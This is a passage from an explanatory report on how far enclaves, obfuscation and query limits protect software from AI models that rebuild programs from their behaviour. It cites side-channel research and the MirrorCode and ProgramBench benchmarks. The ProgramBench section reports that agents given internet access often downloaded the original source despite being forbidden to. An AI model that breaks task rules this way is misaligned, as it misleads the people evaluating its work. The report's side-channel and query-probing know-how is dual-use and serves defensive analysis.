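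Hardware can also make interruptions less useful to an attacker. Intel's AEX-Notify lets an SGX enclave run its own countermeasures after an interruption, before it continues. AMD processors don't have AEX-Notify. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* argues that Intel should build an equivalent for its confidential virtual machines.

*Obelix* (2025) describes a software approach for dividing a program into blocks that look the same to someone stepping through them. It also uses oblivious RAM to conceal which memory locations the program accesses.

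Vendors don't always consider such defences their responsibility. When Puddu and colleagues reported their findings to four providers in November 2022, one of them, Veracruz, replied that side channels were outside its attacker model.

### The cost of source recovery in the four arrangements

If the model only sends requests from outside, an enclave hides the code no better than an ordinary server would, and the model may be able to write a clone from the quotes in either case. The enclave helps if the model, or someone working with it, breaks into the host. With encrypted loading, the intruder would find ciphertext instead of a binary and would have to fall back on side channels.

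Putting the model and the software in separate enclaves gives much the same result. A model in its own enclave cannot control the interrupts or memory tables of the software's enclave. The cloud company controls those through the host, so the software's owner has more to fear from the company than from the model.

In a shared enclave, the model is meant to read the software, and recovering the source takes it almost no effort. The owner could withhold the names and comments by supplying a stripped binary instead of the source. That is a weak barrier against a model like Astra, which solved most of the binaries it attempted in the public test for an average of $13.50 each.

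The enclave makes the most difference on a machine the customer holds, provided the owner uses encrypted loading. To read native code, the customer then needs either a physical attack on the hardware or a specialized side-channel attack, which so far yields only long lists of candidates. If the program runs through a standard interpreter, the customer can get about half of its instructions from a single load. ANSSI is more pessimistic about the hardware as a whole and advises against relying on confidential computing when the host is actively hostile, because attackers have too many known vulnerabilities to choose from.

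A customer can also choose the inputs and repeat them, which Puddu and colleagues' attacker cannot do. Suppose the freight program checks the five-byte customer code one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. By counting the instructions the program runs, a customer can tell how many bytes were right and find the code in at most 1,280 tries, 256 for each byte, instead of up to 1.1 trillion. The company can prevent this by making the program check all five bytes every time, using the same steps whatever the caller enters.

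## What a perfect enclave would still reveal through inputs and outputs

Even a perfect enclave, with no side channels and no way to extract its keys, would still let a model submit inputs to the freight program and see its outputs. No enclave can restrict this access further, because a customer who pays for quotes has to receive correct ones.

This limit applies to the outside caller, separate enclaves and the customer-held machine, but not to a shared enclave, where the model reads the program's text.

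### The black-box standard

Cryptographers already used black-box access as the standard for protected software in the 1980s. In *An Efficient Software Protection Scheme*, a 1989 conference abstract, Ostrovsky imagines a competitor who buys a program and experiments with it to learn how it works. He compares this competitor with someone who has only a "specification oracle", which returns the output and the running time for any input. The protection is secure if the competitor can't efficiently do anything that the person with the oracle couldn't also do.

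Virtual black-box obfuscation applies the same test to software with no special hardware. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, define an obfuscator O as a tool that turns a program P into a new program O(P) and meets three conditions:

- O(P) computes the same function as P.
- O(P) is at most polynomially longer and slower than P.
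- Whatever an analyst can efficiently work out from the text of O(P), someone with only black-box access to P can work out too.

The third condition has a precise form. For every efficient analyst A there must be an efficient simulator S such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S<sup>P</sup>(|P|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|P|)

A takes the obfuscated text as input and answers a yes-or-no question about the program. S answers the same question using only P's length, |P|, and the outputs P gives on inputs S chooses. Their probabilities of answering yes may differ by at most ε, which must shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial in |P| as programs get longer.

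If such a tool existed for every program, the freight company wouldn't need an enclave. It could email the obfuscated program to its customers, who would learn no more from the file than from a quoting service.

### Why no general software method meets the standard

Barak and colleagues proved that no such general tool exists. Their proof starts with two small programs that share two secret strings, α and β. Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

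In the freight example, C is the discount check, α is the customer code and β is a voucher number. D is a tool that tests whether a copy of the discount check issues voucher β for code α.

Anyone who has the text of both programs, however scrambled, can feed C into D and get 1. A person with only black-box access has no text to feed in, and both programs return only zeros until that person guesses one of the secrets. If the secrets are 40 bits long, a million guesses have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success.

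Suppose the owner replaces C with a dummy that always returns zeros. The black-box caller almost certainly notices no difference, but the person with the text can feed the dummy into D, get 0 and know that C was replaced. The text therefore reveals a yes-or-no fact that black-box access does not, which the definition forbids.

To turn this into a result about one program, Barak and colleagues combine C and D and add an input that selects between them. The analyst then feeds one half of the program into the other. If the program has a fixed input length, its own obfuscated text may be too long to fit. Solving this requires more cryptography, which assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. But an efficient obfuscator would itself imply that they exist, so efficient obfuscators are impossible either way.

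The full result is stronger than the two-program sketch. It gives a family of programs for which any working copy lets an analyst rebuild the original source in time roughly proportional to the square of the copy's running time. Someone with only black-box access can't guess even one particular bit of that source better than chance. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or is allowed occasional mistakes.

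Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and a real pricing program doesn't take other programs as input. The theorem leaves open whether someone could obfuscate the freight program, but it does mean that no vendor can truthfully promise virtual black-box protection for every program a customer might bring.

Cryptographers have since built software-only obfuscators that meet weaker definitions, but as of 2017 these were far too slow for a program of 16,000 lines. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017), which uses hardware instead, reports that software-only obfuscation took about 3.3 hours for a function that only recognizes one 80-bit secret, and that running the obfuscated function once took about 3 minutes.

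### How hardware escapes the result

The counterexample works because the analyst can give C's code to D as input. A customer with a secure processor has only an encrypted file, which D can't run. The impossibility result concerns programs that work on any computer, but the encrypted file works only with a chip that contains the key.

Nayak and colleagues designed a processor on this principle, called HOP, and describe it as the first implementation of a provably secure virtual black-box scheme. It works as follows:

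1. The sender, who owns the program, works out a run length T that is enough for any input.
2. The sender encrypts the program under a key that the chip also holds, and attaches T, which is public.
3. The receiver gives the chip the encrypted program and any input she likes.
4. The chip decrypts the program, runs it for exactly T and returns the output.

The proof compares the chip with an imaginary trusted third party, who keeps the program and answers each input with the program's output. No efficient observer can tell the two situations apart except with negligible probability. The receiver therefore learns only the outputs and a few public figures, such as T and the memory size. The fixed run length would also defeat the attack on a discount check that stops at the first wrong byte, because every attempt would take the same time.

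Most of the engineering goes into making all programs look alike from outside. Large programs need memory outside the chip, which the receiver controls and can watch. HOP therefore uses oblivious RAM, which replaces each memory request with many physical accesses that don't reveal the requested address. The timing of requests could also leak information, so the chip always performs a set number of arithmetic steps and then one memory access, inserting dummy steps when the program has nothing suitable to do. T counts memory accesses instead of seconds, because a receiver who slowed the memory down and compared several runs could otherwise work out when the program really finished.

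A receiver might also rewind a run and continue it with old memory contents. HOP derives all its randomness from the secret key, the program and the input, so a repeated run only produces the same memory accesses and the same answer. The proof covers a receiver who stops and swaps programs at any moment, though the prototype didn't yet support this.

A naive version that treats every instruction as a possible memory access would be about 10,000 times slower than an unprotected processor. The optimized design was 8 to 76 times slower on the test programs. At that rate, a freight quote that normally takes 10 milliseconds would take 80 to 760 milliseconds, which most customers would accept.

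The guarantee holds only if the sender trusts the chip and either manufactures it or trusts the manufacturer to keep the key secret. Nayak and colleagues exclude attacks that measure the chip's power use or heat, or that deliberately cause hardware faults. Their standard is stricter than that of commercial enclaves such as SGX, which don't hide memory-access patterns.

HOP also assumes that the program won't leak secrets by itself, for instance through a buffer overflow, a bug in which an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory. This assumption matters more when the caller is an AI than when it is a human. The imaginary third party returns whatever the program outputs, so if a malformed address makes the freight program print part of its own memory, a perfect enclave will deliver that printout as legitimate output. A model that is good at finding such bugs could recover code without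 breaking any part of the black-box guarantee.

### What queries can teach

How much a caller can learn from answers alone depends on the program. The oldest results concern finite-state machines, programs that are always in one of a fixed number of states and change state as inputs arrive.

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about such a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. He gave a method for working out the whole machine, but the effort it takes grows exponentially, and he proved that no method can avoid this. This account comes from Frits Vaandrager's 2017 review of the field, which D'Souza's *Model Learning* (2020) reproduces in part.

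Dana Angluin avoided the exponential cost in 1987 by allowing the learner a second kind of question. Besides membership queries, in which the learner submits a sequence of inputs and sees the result, the learner can make equivalence queries, in which it submits a complete guess at the machine. A teacher who knows the machine either confirms the guess or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the guess is wrong. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that Angluin's algorithm, L*, has become a common tool for designing and checking systems.

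For example, suppose the freight program also had a loyalty rule that discounts every third booking. A customer can either ask for a quote (q), which changes nothing, or make a booking (b). The learner can open a new account at any time, take any series of actions and see whether the next booking is discounted.

The learner starts with three short tests, which show no discount for a new account, after q, or after b. It then proposes the simplest machine that fits these results, which has one state and never gives a discount. The teacher returns the counterexample bb, because two bookings earn a discount on the next one.

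A new account and an account with one booking must therefore be in different states, because one more booking leads to a discount in the second case and not in the first. The learner adds "what happens after one more booking?" as a second test and applies it to every history it knows:

| History | Discount now? | Discount after one more booking? |
|---|---|---|
| New account | No | No |
| b | No | Yes |
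| bb | Yes | No |
| bbb | No | No |

The row for bb matches neither of the earlier rows, so bb leads to a third state. The row for bbb matches the row for a new account, so the third booking leads back to the start. Adding a q to any of the first three histories leaves its row unchanged. The learner now proposes a machine with three states in a ring, where each booking advances the machine one state and a quote doesn't change the state. The teacher confirms it. The whole process takes two equivalence queries and ten different membership queries.

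The number of tests grows slowly for larger machines. For a machine with m states and k possible inputs, the Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* show that a learner needs at most m equivalence queries and about m<sup>2</sup>(1 + k) + m log n membership queries, where n is the number of steps in the longest counterexample. For 1,000 states and ten inputs, that is about 11 million tests, or 31 hours at 10 milliseconds each. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes efficient methods for some richer families, including restricted versions of the context-free languages, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

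Barak and colleagues point out that any family of programs that can be learned exactly from queries is trivial to obfuscate. The owner can run the learning algorithm on the program and publish the result. Because the algorithm uses only the program's answers, the published version reveals nothing that a caller couldn't have found out. The program therefore meets the strictest definition of protection, even though anyone can reproduce its behaviour.

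### The missing teacher

The weak point of Angluin's method in practice is that it needs a teacher to point out mistakes in a proposed clone. The freight program only answers requests for quotes. Vaandrager's review describes the usual substitute, which is to run many test inputs through both programs and compare the outputs. A finite number of tests can't prove that the two match unless there is a known limit on how many states the original has.

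The discount code shows how much the teacher contributes. A machine that reads 40 bits one at a time and accepts only the correct code needs just 42 states, so by the bound above it is easy to learn with a teacher. The learner proposes a machine that rejects every code, and the teacher has to reply with the one code that works. Without a teacher, the learner can only try codes. Knowing a limit on the number of states doesn't help, because every possible code gives a machine of the same size.

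### Functions that queries can't feasibly learn

The discount check is a point function, which gives a special response to one secret input and the same default response to all others. Each wrong guess therefore rules out only that input.

A point function is hard to learn exactly but easy to imitate, because a clone that refuses every code is right on all but one of about 1.1 trillion inputs. The difficulty of learning it exactly protects only the secret value, not the rest of the program.

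Pseudorandom functions are also hard to imitate. Such a function uses a secret key to turn each input into an output, and no efficient observer without the key can tell the outputs from random ones. Seeing a million outputs therefore doesn't help such an observer predict the output for a new input. Barak and colleagues use these functions as their example of programs that a caller can't learn even approximately.

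The freight company's program could attach a tag to every quote, computed from the quote's contents with a secret key, and its depots could refuse any booking without a valid tag. A clone might produce the right price and route, but it couldn't produce the tag for a new quote. This would stop anyone from passing off the clone's quotes as the company's, though a competitor could still use the clone to price its own shipments.

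### The freight program's three secrets

A caller can recover the whole tariff table with 160 quotes. A caller who doesn't know where the 20 weight bands begin and end can find each boundary by bisection, requesting a quote for a weight halfway between two that have different prices and repeating until the boundary is exact. If prices rise with weight and the program accepts whole kilograms up to 20,000, each of the 19 boundaries takes at most about 15 quotes, or 285 in all.

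Finding the 40-bit discount code by guessing takes about 2<sup>39</sup> attempts on average, or 550 billion. At 100 requests a second, one copy of the program would need about 174 years to answer them. Someone who could read the program's text could find the code from its hash in minutes, so hiding the text helps a great deal here. But a customer running a thousand copies in parallel would need only about 64 days, so an owner who delivers software to customers' machines should use a longer code. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of guesses, and 80 bits would put the search out of reach.

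All of this assumes that the company picks its codes at random. If every code consists of five capital letters, only about 11.9 million are possible, although each still occupies 40 bits. Guessing on one copy of the program would then find the code in about 16 hours on average.

The routing method is harder to classify, because a caller sees only its effects on the routes. Suppose the program counts certain mountain roads as 12 per cent longer than they are. If it chooses a 110-kilometre valley road over a 100-kilometre mountain road, the caller can tell that it adds at least 10 per cent. If, between two other towns, it chooses a 100-kilometre mountain road over a 113-kilometre valley road, the caller can tell that it adds no more than 13 per cent.

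The caller can narrow the range further only by finding towns with closer alternatives. If there are none, a clone that adds 11 per cent will match the original on every journey that customers can request. The clone's author still doesn't know the true figure, or whether the program uses a percentage at all, since it might estimate fuel consumption instead. The two programs could therefore give different results when a new road opens.

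Whether that protects the company depends on why the method is valuable. If customers pay for good routes, the clone provides most of the value. If the method is valuable because it finds the same routes as other software with far less computing, black-box access may reveal almost nothing useful. Ostrovsky's oracle would at least disclose the running time of each request, but HOP discloses only the fixed limit T. Barak and colleagues give a similar example, in which Alice has a fast way to factor large numbers and wants to sell a program that uses it without revealing how it works.

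### Whether hardness protects ordinary software

Moore showed that learning a machine from its responses can take exponentially many tests, and even a short program can be impossible to predict if it computes a pseudorandom function. The owner of a complicated program might hope that it is similarly hard to learn.

Most commercial software is easier to reconstruct than the worst case described by Moore's bound, which applies because some machines behave like combination locks. Business programs are written to be useful, so they generally treat similar inputs similarly and produce results that customers can understand. For example, shipping 501 kilograms costs about as much as shipping 502. The owner's manuals, price lists and error messages also explain much of the software's behaviour.

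Vaandrager's review gives some evidence that real systems can be simple when tested from outside. Researchers learned models of the payment software on bank cards from Dutch, German, Swedish and British issuers. Each card took 855 to 1,696 queries, and the models had only four to eight states. Another group built a Lego robot to press the buttons on a bank's card reader and learned a four-state model that exposed a security flaw. Vaandrager suggests that a large program often contains a small state machine that a tester can reveal by choosing suitable inputs.

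These were small devices with narrow interfaces, and researchers chose the inputs carefully, so the results don't show that a 16,000-line program would be as easy to reconstruct. A model with eight states can describe the order in which a bank card accepts commands, but it can't contain the card's cryptographic keys, which remain as hard to guess as before.

L* also starts with no knowledge beyond the list of possible inputs, whereas an AI model has read a great deal of code and documentation and can guess what a program probably does before running it. The model can then use queries to choose among a few plausible versions. If it suspects that the tariff is a fixed charge for each zone plus a rate per kilogram, it can work out the numbers from two quotes per zone, so it needs 16 quotes instead of 160. A few more will show whether the guess was right. The saving disappears if the company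 negotiated each of the 160 prices separately, because the model then can't reliably infer any price from the others. Experiments such as MirrorCode can test how far this kind of knowledge helps a model reconstruct a whole program.

The model can also use prior knowledge to make up for part of the missing teacher. Programmers tend to make exceptions for cases such as zero weights, leap days and island addresses, so the model can test those first. A competitor also rarely needs the certainty that Moore and Angluin sought, because a clone that is right on every request customers actually make is good enough to sell.

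A model still can't reconstruct every program from its inputs and outputs. It can infer from prior knowledge that a program has a field for customer codes, but it can't infer a random code. It can't infer a signing key either, or compute outputs that depend on one. Large bodies of arbitrary data also can't be copied quickly. A table of 100 million individually negotiated prices takes 100 million queries, however well the model understands freight. The model will probably also miss rare, undocumented exceptions, such as a surcharge on shipments of exactly 777 kilograms to one zone. If only the company knows why the surcharge exists, the model has no reason to test that weight.

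## How much of a program models can rebuild by running it

Two benchmarks published in 2026 measure how well AI models can rebuild a real program that they may run but not read. A perfect enclave would leave a model in much the same position. Epoch AI, a research group, built MirrorCode with METR, an organization that tests how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) describes the other benchmark, which comes from Meta, Stanford and Harvard. In both, the model must reproduce the program's behaviour but may write the code in any way.

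### How MirrorCode works

MirrorCode has 25 command-line programs for AI agents to rebuild, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters, and programs for cryptography and compression. The agent gets the documentation, a set of example tests and a copy of the program that it can run with any arguments. It has to write the whole program again without the source code or internet access.

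The clone's output must match the original's exactly, including error messages. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, which Epoch AI took from the original's test suite, from real data and from language models. On average, 34 per cent of the tests stay hidden until scoring, so an agent can't succeed by storing the answers to the tests it has seen. It solves a task only if its program passes every test.

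Scoring runs in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original program, so an agent can't pass by submitting a wrapper, a short script that forwards each request to the original. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

The visible tests partly serve as the teacher in Angluin's method, because the agent can run its unfinished clone against them at any time and learn which inputs it gets wrong. A real customer may have something similar. For example, a shipper with three years of old quotes from the freight program could check a clone against them without making any new requests.

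### Rebuilding gotree

Epoch AI's main example is the bioinformatics toolkit gotree, which has roughly 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and a hypothetical $100 an hour, that would cost $8,000 to $68,000.

The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. They failed only an edge case in a niche command that changes date annotations. Under the benchmark's rules, the task counts as unsolved, but Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect. Few people who want a substitute for gotree would notice the difference.

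The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports the overall scores at launch: Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 44 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32 per cent. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none fully rebuilt any of the largest, although one run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Failed attempts still usually passed at least 90 per cent of the tests. Epoch AI says the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30 per cent.

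Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses a harder set of tasks, which leaves out the small programs and has models rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. A model gets three attempts at each task, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt. Leaderboard scores therefore can't be compared directly with the launch results.

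### How ProgramBench works

Yang and colleagues used AI agents to turn 200 open-source projects into tasks:

1. An agent compiles the project into a program that runs.
2. An agent reads the source code and writes tests of the program's behaviour, while measuring how much of the code those tests exercise.
3. The researchers put the compiled program and its user documentation in a new container, an isolated software environment. They set the file's permissions so that a model can run the program but not read it.
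4. The model being tested has up to 1,000 steps and six hours to write a replacement, without internet access.

The original programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines, with a median of 8,635. They include the video tool FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. There are 248,853 tests in total, and the model never sees any of them.

Yang and colleagues tested nine models on 200 programs, and none produced a clone that passed all of a program's tests. Opus 4.7 did best on a looser measure, which requires a clone to pass at least 95 per cent of the tests. It met that standard for six programs, or 3 per cent. The median program has 770 tests, so a clone could fail 38 of them and still meet the looser standard.

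Most attempts partly succeeded. Opus 4.7 passed an average of 51 per cent of each program's tests, from about 74 per cent for the easiest group of programs to 25 per cent for the hardest.

The strict score stayed at zero for less than a week after the paper's date of 6 May 2026. On 12 May, one of the paper's lead authors announced the first complete solution in Lieret (2026), *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. GPT-5.5 solved the task at two reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other.

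The launch scores for both benchmarks come from models that are no longer the strongest available. Newer models have improved quickly at the related task of reading binaries, as the SRE-Bench results show, so a software owner should treat the launch scores as a minimum for what a customer's agent can do now.

### Why one model scored 56 per cent and zero

Opus 4.7 led both benchmarks at launch, but it fully solved more than half of the tasks in MirrorCode and none in ProgramBench. This is partly because MirrorCode agents can see most of the tests, while ProgramBench agents have to guess which behaviour matters. The choice of programs also differs. According to Yang and colleagues, MirrorCode's early programs were vetted by hand to check that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild them. ProgramBench accepts almost any program that compiles, works offline and behaves consistently.

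Opus 4.7 also spent far less on ProgramBench, an average of $3.81 per task against $251 on gotree. Agents chose to submit their work in 98 per cent of all runs, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits on steps and time didn't hold the models back. They also found only a weak correlation between a run's cost and its score.

That correlation compares different models working on different programs, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model had to keep working on the same program. An agent that sees no failing tests may also stop because it wrongly believes it has finished. The published results don't separate these explanations.

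A competitor that badly wants to clone the freight program works under conditions closer to MirrorCode's. It can spend hundreds of dollars, compare the clone's quotes with old ones, and send the agent back to work whenever they differ.

### Source code the models may have memorized

Both benchmarks use open-source programs, so a model may have read their source code during training and could reproduce it from memory instead of working it out from the program's behaviour. A model couldn't do this with the freight program, because its source has never been public. Any memorization would therefore make the benchmarks overstate the danger to the freight program's owner.

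Epoch AI checked for signs that models had memorized its programs. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results, though it can't rule out that memorization helped. It expects the measured abilities to carry over to programs models have never seen.

Yang and colleagues also checked for memorisation by making models use a different programming language from the original program. The two Claude Opus models' scores fell noticeably, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2 per cent, and the others hardly changed. If models had mainly been copying remembered text, most of the scores should have fallen. But the check is fairly weak, because a model that remembers a program in Go may be able to translate it into Python.

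In *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task variant of the benchmark, Vetto argues that having seen a program's code may help a model less than people expect. The argument rests on an analogy with the "reversal curse", not on a measurement. A model that has learned a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other, so a model that has read a program's source may be unable to retrieve it when it sees only the program's outputs.

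Some of what looks like memorization would also help a model rebuild private software. A model that knows a public file format, or how programmers usually handle command-line options, can apply that knowledge to a program it has never seen.

Models that can look up the original code often do so. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but prohibited cheating, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating in 20 to 36 per cent of tasks for the three stronger models tested. Most of the flagged agents had looked up the source code, for example by downloading the project or installing it through a package manager. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, so these percentages are rough. An agent wouldn't find the freight program's code by searching, but it could find the code of any open-source routing library the program contains.

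### Tests for behaviour that nobody could find

The agent that writes ProgramBench's tests can read the source code, while the model being tested can't. Critics object that the tests may therefore cover behaviour that no reasonable amount of experimenting would reveal. The extreme case is a program with a back door that opens only for one secret string, which the test writer can see in the source but the model has no way of guessing.

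Yang and colleagues reply that a model can discover any tested behaviour by running the same command on the original program. They audited all 200 tasks and found no tests that used options or subcommands missing from the program's documentation. They also identified five programs whose outputs might depend on details such as rounding, inspected the tests for those programs and found none that required such details.

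One critic, however, reported that the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, cover two subcommands that the supplied documentation doesn't mention. Vetto also audited the released tasks and built its own version to deal with the flaws it found. It checks for duplicate tests, faulty environments, opportunities to cheat and unfair requirements.

The reply by Yang and colleagues shows that a solution exists but does not address how long it would take to find. If the freight program were a ProgramBench task, the test writer could read the discount check and add a test that enters the correct customer code. Every model would almost certainly fail that test, and the task would count as unsolved, though a model's clone might still give the right price for every other request. A low strict score can therefore result from one well-hidden secret, even when models can rebuild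 the rest of the program.

### What passing the tests shows

Finite tests can also make a clone look better than it is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a program that passes every test may still differ from the original on other inputs. Their tests run about 80 per cent of the original's lines on average, but only 47 per cent for FFmpeg. Even when a test runs a line, it doesn't show that the clone reproduces that line's behaviour for every input.

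Suppose a clone of the freight program passes all 770 tests in a random sample of customers' requests. If the clone's true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)<sup>770</sup>, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 0.4 per cent. A tester could therefore be fairly confident that the clone is wrong on no more than one request in 250. A business that prices 10,000 shipments a day might still issue up to 39 wrong quotes daily.

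The agent writes ProgramBench's tests to reach as much of the code as possible, so they aren't a random sample and probably exercise rarely used features more than ordinary use would. A clone that fails 5 per cent of the tests might satisfy almost every customer, or it might lack the one command everyone needs. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed isn't a reliable guide to the share of the program that works.

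Poorly written tests can also inflate scores. In an early version, a dummy program passed an average of 18.5 per cent of each task's tests, often because a test checked only that the program ended without an error. Automatic checks on the tests reduced this to 3.7 per cent, and the researchers then removed the tests that the dummy could still pass.

### How the clones differ from the originals

The rebuilt programs often look very different internally from the originals. Yang and colleagues compared rebuilt programs that passed at least 75 per cent of their tests with the originals.

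| | Original | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Median number of files | 15 | 3 |

The four models examined more closely wrote only 10 to 29 per cent as many functions as the human programmers, and their functions were longer on average. Across all runs, the models chose the original program's main language only half the time. In an interview with Snorkel AI, a company that supplies AI training data, Yang said that a model could in principle score 80 per cent by putting everything into single Python files, but that he would want more than that.

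Some of the difference in length may come from missing features, since these solutions could fail up to a quarter of their tests. The results still fit the definition of a behavioural clone, because the models reproduced much of what the programs do without recovering how their authors had written them.

ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use either, and Yang and colleagues note that a successful clone could be orders of magnitude slower than the original. Passing the tests therefore wouldn't show that a model had recovered a fast routing method.

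### ArtCraft and the Adobe programs

The benchmarks don't cover large commercial programs with graphical interfaces, but a case from October 2026 gives some evidence about them, though it is much less precise. Brandon Thomas, a software engineer, released ArtCraft, a free, open-source suite that imitates much of Adobe's creative software. According to gen-ai.news' *Someone Rebuilt Free, Open-Source Versions of Photoshop, Premiere, and Lightroom Using AI* (2026), the suite offers alternatives to Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere, Lightroom, Acrobat, After Effects and InDesign, and runs on macOS, Windows and Linux.

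The project describes its programs as clean-room reimplementations. In *Recreating Adobe*, Guadamuz (2026) explains that they are built from public specifications and observations of Adobe's software, without copying its code or other assets. ArtCraft's image editor, for instance, uses Adobe's published description of the PSD file format. Guadamuz says nobody yet knows whether the clean-room claim would stand up to scrutiny.

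Sources disagree about the AI's role. Guadamuz cites a report that Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the programs, but says it is unclear how much of the code the model generated and how much Thomas directed. gen-ai.news also describes extensive AI assistance. But Leong (2026), in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*, calls the suite AI-generated, and according to the headline of PHLEARN's *ArtCraft* (2026), AI cloned Photoshop in two weeks.

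The two-week figure matches the time between Opus 5.5's release on 22 September and the first reports about ArtCraft on 7 October. The figure would be wrong if Thomas had started earlier with other tools, and Guadamuz treats the speed as an open question.

The clones also have "some big problems", according to the headline of Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*. The released programs show that one developer with AI tools can publish broad imitations of major commercial products, but not that the imitations behave identically to the originals, which is what MirrorCode and ProgramBench measure.

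If the clean-room account is accurate, running Adobe's programs in enclaves wouldn't have prevented ArtCraft, because Thomas never needed to read their code. Encrypted loading might have made ArtCraft much harder to build if the model worked from decompiled code instead.

### How the benchmarks differ from a deployed enclave

An agent in either benchmark can run the original program for free, on as many inputs as its overall budget allows. The freight company can charge for each quote, slow down its answers or refuse suspicious requests. It isn't clear how much these measures would hinder an agent trying to rebuild the program, because the benchmarks don't vary the number of queries.

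ProgramBench gives a rough idea of how many queries an agent uses. Opus 4.7 issued a median of 157 commands per task, and about 23 per cent of its actions, or around 35 commands, probed the original program. The true number of queries could be much larger, because one command can run the program many times. Opus 4.7 also solved none of these tasks completely, so 35 commands may have been too few.

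The agents also receive full user documentation and, in MirrorCode, example tests. A private pricing service might publish only a short description of its input fields, leaving the model more to discover. But customers usually need some instructions, and the freight program has far fewer options than gotree.

Command-line programs are easy to copy because they take text or files and usually return the same answer each time. ProgramBench excludes programs that depend on the internet and discards tests whose results vary between runs. Many commercial services, however, depend on live data. If the freight company updates its prices every morning, a clone with yesterday's table will soon be wrong, and its author will have to keep buying quotes to correct it. The clone can still reproduce the parts that change slowly, such as input checks and routing rules.

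The benchmarks count a task as solved only if the clone passes every test, including those that check the exact wording of error messages. A competitor can sell a pricing tool with differently worded error messages, so Opus 4.7's score of 56 per cent on MirrorCode may understate the share of those programs it could replace in practice.

Both benchmarks isolate their programs in Docker containers rather than enclaves, and ProgramBench relies on file permissions to stop the model from reading the program. Replacing the container with a leak-free enclave wouldn't change the outputs an outside caller receives.

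An agent might learn more about a program on a customer-held machine than the benchmarks allow. ProgramBench's rules forbid tools that trace the original program as it runs. Someone who controls the host of a real enclave can't use those tools inside it, but can record timing and memory accesses, as Puddu and colleagues did. An agent could combine those records with the program's outputs. For example, it might notice that a certain weight triggers an extra calculation even when the price looks ordinary, which could lead it to a rare surcharge it would otherwise have no reason to test for.

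## Limiting what the model may ask

When a model has only black-box access, the software's owner decides how many requests to answer, how much detail to give and which functions to offer. Each restriction also affects honest customers, so restrictions work best when they limit something that a copier needs and honest customers don't.

### Capping the number of queries

The freight program takes 10 milliseconds to answer a request, so the 160 requests that reveal its tariff table take 1.6 seconds. If the company limits each customer to 100 requests a day, a model can make 100 on the first day and the other 60 on the second, so the limit delays the loss of the table by less than two days. If the count resets at midnight, a model that starts at 11.59 p.m. can finish a minute later.

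A model that starts without the weight bands takes slightly longer. It needs up to 285 quotes to find the band boundaries in one zone, and those quotes also give it that zone's prices. It needs another 140 quotes for the other seven zones and finishes on the fifth day.

To keep the whole table from a customer for a year, the company would have to allow fewer than 160 quotes, or about one every 2.3 days, which is too few for any regular shipper. An honest customer also collects the table by using the service. If its shipments were spread evenly over the 160 combinations, it would see every price after about 905 quotes on average, or roughly nine days at 100 quotes a day. Real shipments cluster in a few combinations, so prices for the rare combinations would take longer to appear.

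The routing method is partly protected. If the company serves 500 towns, there are 124,750 pairs, and requesting the route for every pair would take about 3.4 years. But a model can test for a suspected rule about mountain roads by requesting routes for only the few pairs where a mountain road and a valley road are almost equally good.

The cap protects the discount code best. At 100 guesses a day, finding a random 40-bit code takes about 15 million years on average. An honest customer has one code and rarely mistypes it, so the company could allow only five wrong codes a day and inconvenience almost nobody.

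### Giving less away in each answer

The company could round its quotes to the nearest $10. A competitor who copies the table then knows each price to within $5, which is enough to undercut the company. If the rounded quote is $400, the true price is at least $395, and the competitor can charge $392. Honest customers don't know the exact price until the invoice arrives. If the company charges the rounded price instead, the copied table shows exactly what customers pay.

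Rounding protects the prices even less if each zone charges a fixed amount plus a rate per kilogram. Two quotes for weights 20,000 kilograms apart, each wrong by up to $5, give the rate to within a twentieth of a cent per kilogram.

Customers would lose little if the program gave less detail about routes. Most need a price and a delivery date, and only the driver needs the list of roads. Without that list, a model can't easily infer when the program chooses a valley road over a mountain road, unless the choice changes the price or the date.

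Error messages can reveal a lot about the software. If the company's codes consist of five capital letters, a message explaining this format cuts the search from 1.1 trillion codes to 11.9 million. Replying only "request refused" avoids this, but a customer who mistypes an address then can't tell what went wrong and has to phone the company.

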